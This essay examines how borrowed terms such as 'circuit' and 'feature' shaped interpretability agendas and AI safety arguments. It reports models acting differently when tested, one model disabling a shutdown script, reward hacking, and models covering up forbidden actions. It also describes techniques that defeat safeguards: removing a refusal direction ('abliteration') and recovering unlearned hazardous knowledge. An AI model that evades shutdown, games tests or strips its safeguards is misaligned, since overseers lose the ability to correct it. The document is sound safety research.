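*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for tying research to concrete safety goals, and its leading example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.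 They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change:

- Models now show behaviour worth investigating, such as scheming and awareness of being tested, and researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal and then see whether others can find it.
- Progress towards full reverse-engineering had been disappointing. Dictionaries had errors that showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made ablations hard to interpret.
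- Most existing techniques struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length.
- AGI might arrive within two to five years, so the team puts extra value on work that would pay off by then.

Researchers investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down began by reading its written reasoning, because they judged that more elaborate interpretability methods would take substantial resources to apply to such a large model. The reasoning seemed to show confusion about whether to finish the task or allow the shutdown. The researchers ended their investigation after finding that the model always allowed the shutdown once the prompt made clear that it took priority.

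Two of the team's obstacles, superposition and self-repair, are ways in which networks differ from what "neuron" and "circuit" suggest. But none of the team's stated reasons is about vocabulary. It says the new work is no longer mechanistic interpretability and adds that "Semantics are unimportant here."

The essay also contains the best evidence that a label constrained people's choices. The team warns researchers against limiting themselves to work that "looks like" classic mechanistic interpretability. It admits to a bias towards fancy techniques, and says it used to believe that methods using a model's internals were inherently more rigorous than methods using only its inputs and outputs. The team held this belief before it had evidence for it, and the word "mechanistic", which suggests looking inside a machine, may have encouraged it. Professional taste would also explain the belief,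 since people who have spent years learning to work with activations tend to prefer problems that need them.

One of the team's rules is that a researcher who thinks an insight is real should find evidence for it that doesn't depend purely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, the claim that a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail is stronger evidence than the claim that an SAE entry seems to represent awareness of being tested. The first claim would mean something even to a person who had never heard of features.

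Critics of the pragmatic turn worry that it will crowd out other research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that work on internals carries extra overhead and has to compete with methods that don't, so the work that survives is the work that beat the baseline, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision* argues, however, that a proxy task can test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. It also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly write about lying. Unlike "feature", the word "proxy" at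 least implies that success at the task can differ from success at the goal.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the older aim for longer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes that aim as fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components and explaining how the components interact. By December 2026, the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on models' cognition at different levels of abstraction.

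The behaviour of recent models gives researchers reasons to study model internals. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who rely on reading what a model writes may therefore miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Alignment training also often generalises poorly, changing a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

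These reasons don't concern vocabulary either, but they complicate DeepMind's advice from a year earlier. Reading a model's written reasoning was the low-effort method to try first. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers with the same practical attitude will return to studying the models' internals.

The vocabulary is changing along with the agenda. Lindsey writes about cognition and thinking, and the DeepMind team lists "model psychology" among its promising areas, including questions about whether models have goals or beliefs. The new questions seem to have come before the new words. But psychological terms have connotations too, and researchers will have to ask many of the same questions about "belief" that they have had to ask about "feature".

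### Starting from the top

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in their 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the field had chosen the wrong direction. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists the essay among critiques of the area, which it estimates has 100 to 200 full-time staff. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour depends on so many interactions that people are unlikely to explain it by working up from the smallest parts. A full account of the parts may also never be short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead start with patterns across many neurons that correspond to a behaviour, and work down only as needed. This approach is known as representation engineering, and Hendrycks co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced it.

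The usual reply, made by Williams and colleagues, is that mechanisms exist at many levels. A meteorologist who explains rain by a cold front sliding under warm air has described parts, what they do and how they are arranged, without tracking individual molecules. A direction spread over a whole layer can be part of a mechanism in the same sense. On this view, Hendrycks and Hiscott have refuted a connotation of "mechanism", that the parts must be small, but their argument doesn't undermine the concept itself.

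The many-levels reply is correct, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical point about where to begin. The Sonnet 4.5 case favours their view, since one coarse direction was enough. The recent return to neurons favours the other side, because Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods. Researchers who take the many-levels reply seriously should be willing to start at whichever level gives results. If "mechanistic" has led people to assume that the smallest level is the serious one, Hendrycks and Hiscott have identified a real effect of the word.

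### Other explanations

Several other things could explain why researchers invested in feature dictionaries and then moved on.

| Explanation | What it accounts for | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed words | The search for one complete list of features, and the use of reconstruction error to score it | Why the boom began in 2022 and 2023, years after people adopted the word |
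| Available tools | The growth in SAE work soon after teams showed that the method could be used on language models | Why DeepMind cut back while SAEs were still improving |
| Computing cost | The preference for reading a model's reasoning or changing the prompt first | Why Anthropic went on using SAEs |
| Safety deadlines | The preference at both companies for work that pays off soon | Why SAEs in particular lost out to simpler methods |
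| Plain results | DeepMind's decision to cut back SAEs but keep them for discovery | Why the team spent months on reconstruction error first |

Experimental results best explain the change in how researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers dropped SAEs roughly where they performed badly and kept them where they performed well. Neel Nanda also became more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

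Deadlines also affect research agendas, though researchers can draw different conclusions from them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability had to move fast to mature in time. Recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track, so he saw urgency as a reason to invest more in it. A few months later, the DeepMind team took the lack of time as grounds to stop waiting for full understanding.

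The remaining case is the months spent on reconstruction error, where the word "feature" most plausibly made a difference. But reconstruction error is easy to compute and gives every new method a score to improve on, so machine learning researchers might have tried to reduce it whatever they called the dictionary's entries. No team lists vocabulary among its reasons, though if Mitchell is right that such terms influence experts unconsciously, the experts wouldn't know to list them.

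### What the borrowing was good for

The borrowed words also helped researchers, and may have suggested some of the tests on curve detectors. AI researchers would probably have invented ablation anyway, but they could learn from neuroscientists how lesions can mislead before repeating the same mistakes. Sparse coding is a clearer example, since its inventors developed it with the visual cortex in mind decades before anyone applied it to a language model.

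A shared word also helps people organise. When Sharkey rejected "pre-paradigmatic", the commenter TsviBT asked what to call a field that has no satisfactory paradigm for the problems that matter. Someone suggested just saying that it lacks good paradigms. The reply was that people need a word, not a description, before they can easily discuss a kind of situation and plan around it. This is a fair point, and it applies equally to "circuit". The word helped a scattered group of researchers know what sort of thing to look for and what to compare when they had found it.

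Few neuroscientists have tried to understand large language models, despite the shared vocabulary. Sharkey finds this surprising, given how similar the methods and objects of study are.

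## Effects on safety arguments

The borrowed words could do more damage in safety arguments than in research agendas. A team that studies the wrong unit for a year loses a year, but a company that accepts a bad argument may release a dangerous model. The vocabulary makes one argument seem especially natural:

1. Deception has a circuit. This needs causal sparsity (few parts matter when the model deceives) and localizability (they are the same parts every time).
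2. Researchers can find the circuit. This needs completeness, which here means that nothing outside the circuit can produce deception on any input.
3. Having found it, they can watch it or remove it. Watching it needs localizability. Removing it needs modularity, because the rest of the model has to keep working.
4. A model without the circuit is safe. This needs completeness again, and also stability under further training, so that deception doesn't return or move elsewhere when someone trains the model more.

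### Amodei's brain scan

Published versions of the argument are more careful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei describes the long-run goal as a "brain scan" that would have "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including tendencies to lie and to seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses MRI scans, first to diagnose a disease and then, after prescribing a drug, to check whether the drug is working. He wants to look inside models because a deceptive model's answers are poor evidence, and he compares questioning one to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

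Amodei's comparison to a brain scan suggests that a model's problems have a location, because people associate brain scans with tumours, which have a definite place and boundary. He also likens strengthening a feature to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". But his argument doesn't require that much precision. He expects the scan to find problems with high probability, not certainty. In his example, the doctor prescribes a drug rather than surgery, then scans again to check whether it is working. He also thinks it is too early for governments to mandate such scans, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

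*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) comes closer to the full argument. The survey describes the aim as methods that "directly modify or constrain the problematic circuits while preserving beneficial capabilities". It cites work in which ablating certain attention heads and MLPs reduced toxic output with little effect on other abilities. Reducing toxic output is useful, but it is much easier than guaranteeing that none remains. The survey also notes that automated searches may miss circuits spread widely through a model.

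### Whether deception is one thing

A deception circuit can exist only if "deception" refers to one thing inside the model. Williams and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They ask what lying and deception are, whether current models have the mental states that either requires, and how to identify those states.

On a common philosophical account, a liar says something they believe to be false. People can also deceive with misleading true statements or by leaving something out. An AI agent might report that a test passed when it failed, do badly on purpose in an evaluation, or flatter a user. Misreporting the test may require the model to represent the real result and say something else, while flattery may need only a tendency to agree. These behaviours could depend on quite different neurons, so one mechanism may not explain both.

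Deception requires some abilities that are also useful for other things. A model that misleads a user has to keep track of what the user believes, but so does a model that teaches well. A supposed deception neuron could therefore be like the Donkey Kong transistors, and matter just as much for teaching.

A defender of the argument can reply that different kinds of deception may still share something. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) offers some support. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, for example by copying the answer key. The team compared activations on simple made-up coding examples and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour. One of the texts that activated it most was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Probes for the signal also worked well on data they were not trained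 on.

This suggests that various kinds of cheating share a signal, but they could still use different circuits, just as different infections can cause a fever. It is also unclear whether the signal appears in deception unrelated to passing a test.

### Finding all of it

The evidence for causal sparsity gives some reason to think that researchers could find the parts involved in a behavior. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain a model's choice between two verb forms. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, a team looking for deception could also interpret most of the parts it searched.

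Researchers can easily test how a model chooses between "is" and "are" by writing thousands of matched sentences, but they can't write matched examples of a kind of deception they haven't thought of. Amodei's estimates suggest how much there is to search. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the team had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. He also expects there to be millions of circuits, of which researchers had identified only a small number, by hand.

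A high faithfulness score can make a partial explanation look complete. Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 10,000 prompts and it reproduces the model's behaviour on 97% of them. The researcher studies the circuit, finds nothing deceptive in it and concludes that the model doesn't deceive. The model could still have deceived on 50 of those prompts:

| Model's behaviour | Prompts | Prompts where the circuit matches the model | Share |
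|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,950 | 9,700 | 97.5% |
| Deceptive | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,700 | 97% |

The circuit fails on 300 prompts, which could include all 50 deceptive ones. Even a circuit that matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts could miss every case of deception. If the 300 failures were random, they would include only one or two of the deceptive prompts on average. But they probably aren't random, because a search that keeps the parts that matter on most prompts will tend to drop parts that matter only on unusual ones.

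The researcher could reply by reading the 300 failures, which wouldn't take long, and by reporting faithfulness separately for the prompts on which the model misbehaved. Both are good practice, but they help only if the sample contains the behaviour. If a model deceives on one prompt in 100,000, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains no example is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

If one answer in 100,000 were deceptive, a service that answered ten million prompts a day would give about 100 deceptive answers daily. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. Such failures seem most likely when the behaviour is rare.

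### Removing a behaviour and removing knowledge

People do remove behaviours from models, sometimes well enough for their purposes. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. These are open models from which someone has removed a direction associated with refusal, so that they agree to almost any request. A user who wants a compliant model can tolerate occasional refusals, but a developer who removes deception for safety has a much stricter goal, because a few remaining cases could be the dangerous ones.

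Unlearning can appear to work even when the knowledge remains in the model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed results. On a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing, when they had to pick A, B, C or D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

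The unlearning methods hid the knowledge in two main ways:

- In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with certain inputs. It disrupted the model's later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked like this.
- Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seemed to let the answer form partway through the model and suppress it near the output. They had strengthened neurons that were active on all kinds of text, usually by 3 to 50 times and in TAR's case by hundreds.

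For two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed a single direction from the activations. The share of questions with the right answer ranked first then rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. In a few models, they recovered some of the answers by restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state.

The suppression was therefore much easier to localize than the knowledge. In the companion paper, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose 15 of the 18 facts they tested. A team that looks for what changed during unlearning may find a small set of neurons, but these could block the answer rather than store it.

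Other work supports the same conclusion. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that compared each layer's activations on the same English inputs with and without unlearning. Adding the difference back recovered part of the forgotten material, including in other languages, especially Chinese. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) calls the result an "illusion of forgetting" and notes that methods which edit features or activations typically make the localizability assumption, that sensitive information sits in identifiable neurons or subspaces.

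Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile when a company keeps its model's weights private, because a user who can only type prompts may never get past the block. The risk is greater for open models, because anyone can train them further. According to 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested in 2024 whether further training could recover hidden knowledge. They trained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. The models then regained 88% of their original accuracy on other facts that could not be inferred from the ones used in training.

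The best defense of removal is that developers can build modularity into a model. Anthropic and AE Studio have developed a method called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). It adds neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge that can help both attackers and defenders). When the model trains on text from a category, training updates only that category's group, which a developer can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any production model.

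GRAM would also be harder to apply to deception than to cybersecurity. A developer can sort many documents by subject, but deception appears in novels, history books and advice about fraud, and a model may need to understand it to warn people. It would be difficult to send what the model learns about deception to one group of neurons without also sending much of what it learns about human behaviour.

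### After more training

A circuit may move if developers train the model against it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example. Suppose a model represents "cat" at the position [0.8, 0, 0.35], and its developers penalise activations there. If representing cats helps the model earn reward, training will favour versions that represent them somewhere else. The developers would no longer see the signal, even though the model still had the concept. Naseem reports a related weakness in lie detectors, which work less well when training has taught a model to evade them.

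One answer is to keep the detector out of training and use it only on the finished model, so that training doesn't reward the model for moving the concept. Developers can repeat the scan after every update, as Amodei's doctor does. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) reuses neurons whose functions pretraining had already set. If that is generally true, a detector may keep working after ordinary updates. The finding is weaker evidence about updates that penalise the detected signal. Even without new training, later layers can partly compensate for a part that someone removes.

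A model that never deceives could also be unsafe. It could openly help a criminal write malware, or it could damage a computer system by mistake. The argument's conclusion follows only if deception was the only danger in question.

### Detectors and steering

Many uses of interpretability avoid most of these problems because they don't have to establish as much. A detector, for example, needs only a signal that is reliably present when the behaviour occurs, even if that signal comes from a side effect of the behaviour or the behaviour has many causes.

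Goodfire's team, for example, used probes to detect reward hacking without working out how the models cheat. The team tested three open models on three common benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The probes caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agent's written reasoning.

A detector can be useful even if many of its alarms are false. In the earlier example, there were 50 cases of deception in 10,000 prompts. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest answers would raise about 145 alarms, of which 45 would be correct. A reviewer could read about 145 conversations instead of 10,000 and find most of the deception. But the detector would miss five cases, so it couldn't support a claim that the model never deceives.

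Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons can serve as detectors, with no extra training or labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already has good labels should therefore probably train a classifier, but neurons may be more useful for a new problem that nobody has labelled yet.

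To steer a model, a researcher needs a causal handle, meaning something that reliably changes the model's behaviour when the researcher changes it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer a model about as well as trained methods. A neuron can be a causal handle without being the only cause of the behaviour or having only one function. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude", which Amodei describes, kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one feature. This is clear evidence that the feature was a causal handle, but it doesn't show that the feature contained everything the model knew about the bridge.

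A direction that helps detect a behavior may not be much use for controlling it. In November 2026 Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to make probes to detect backdoored models. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone checking a downloaded model wouldn't know the trigger. The team also warns that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

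### Auditing finetuned models

Auditors look for problems without knowing in advance what they are, so an audit resembles Amodei's brain scan more than a detector for one behaviour does. Amodei mentions an early exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

Shone and Dunlap ran a larger test by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used 68 adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. Of these, 58 produced a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean controls. Some had taught the model false facts or to assume a user's gender. Others made it give hints about a secret word that it would never say. An AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

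| What the auditor could use | Share of audits that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus the directions in which finetuning had changed the model most | 61% |
| Both of these, plus readings from neurons | 75% |

One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor that had neuron readings identified it all three times. This is an advantage over testing behaviour alone, and it didn't require finding a complete circuit.

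The audit was easier than a real one in some ways. The auditor could compare each model with a clean original, and finetuning had usually added one specific behaviour. A developer checking a new frontier model has no harmless version to compare it with. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits, although it had descriptions of the training to check them against.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents another auditing tool, which trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, even if they are false, the researchers checked their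 findings with other methods.

In 2025 Amodei gave Anthropic the goal of being able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. An auditor that succeeds 75% of the time on planted behaviours finds most of them, but whether it would do as well on problems nobody planted is much less certain.

### Claims and the evidence they need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table below lists claims that such a case might include about an unwanted behaviour, from least to most demanding. A team with evidence for a claim near the top shouldn't use a word like "circuit" or "removed" to suggest one near the bottom.

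| Claim | What it depends on | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| "Our monitor catches most cases of this behaviour" | A reliable signal | Rates of missed cases and false alarms on new kinds of example, including some where the model's text looks innocent |
| "We can reduce this behaviour by steering" | A causal handle | A larger effect than random directions have, measured on ordinary written answers, with little damage to other abilities |
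| "These few parts control the behaviour on these prompts" | Causal sparsity | Ablating the parts stops the behaviour, and keeping only those parts preserves it |
| "The behaviour is located in these parts" | Localizability | The same fixed set accounts for the behaviour across varied prompts, and other search methods don't find a different set that works as well |
| "We removed the behaviour and left everything else alone" | Modularity and completeness | Rewording, probing, steering and further training all fail to bring it back, and related abilities still work |
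| "The model has no way of producing this behaviour" | Completeness | A thorough search for inputs and internal changes that produce it, with results for rare cases reported separately from the average |
| "The model will still be safe after we update it" | Stability under further training, as well as everything that the original safety claim depends on | The same tests repeated after each update, using detectors that developers have kept out of training |
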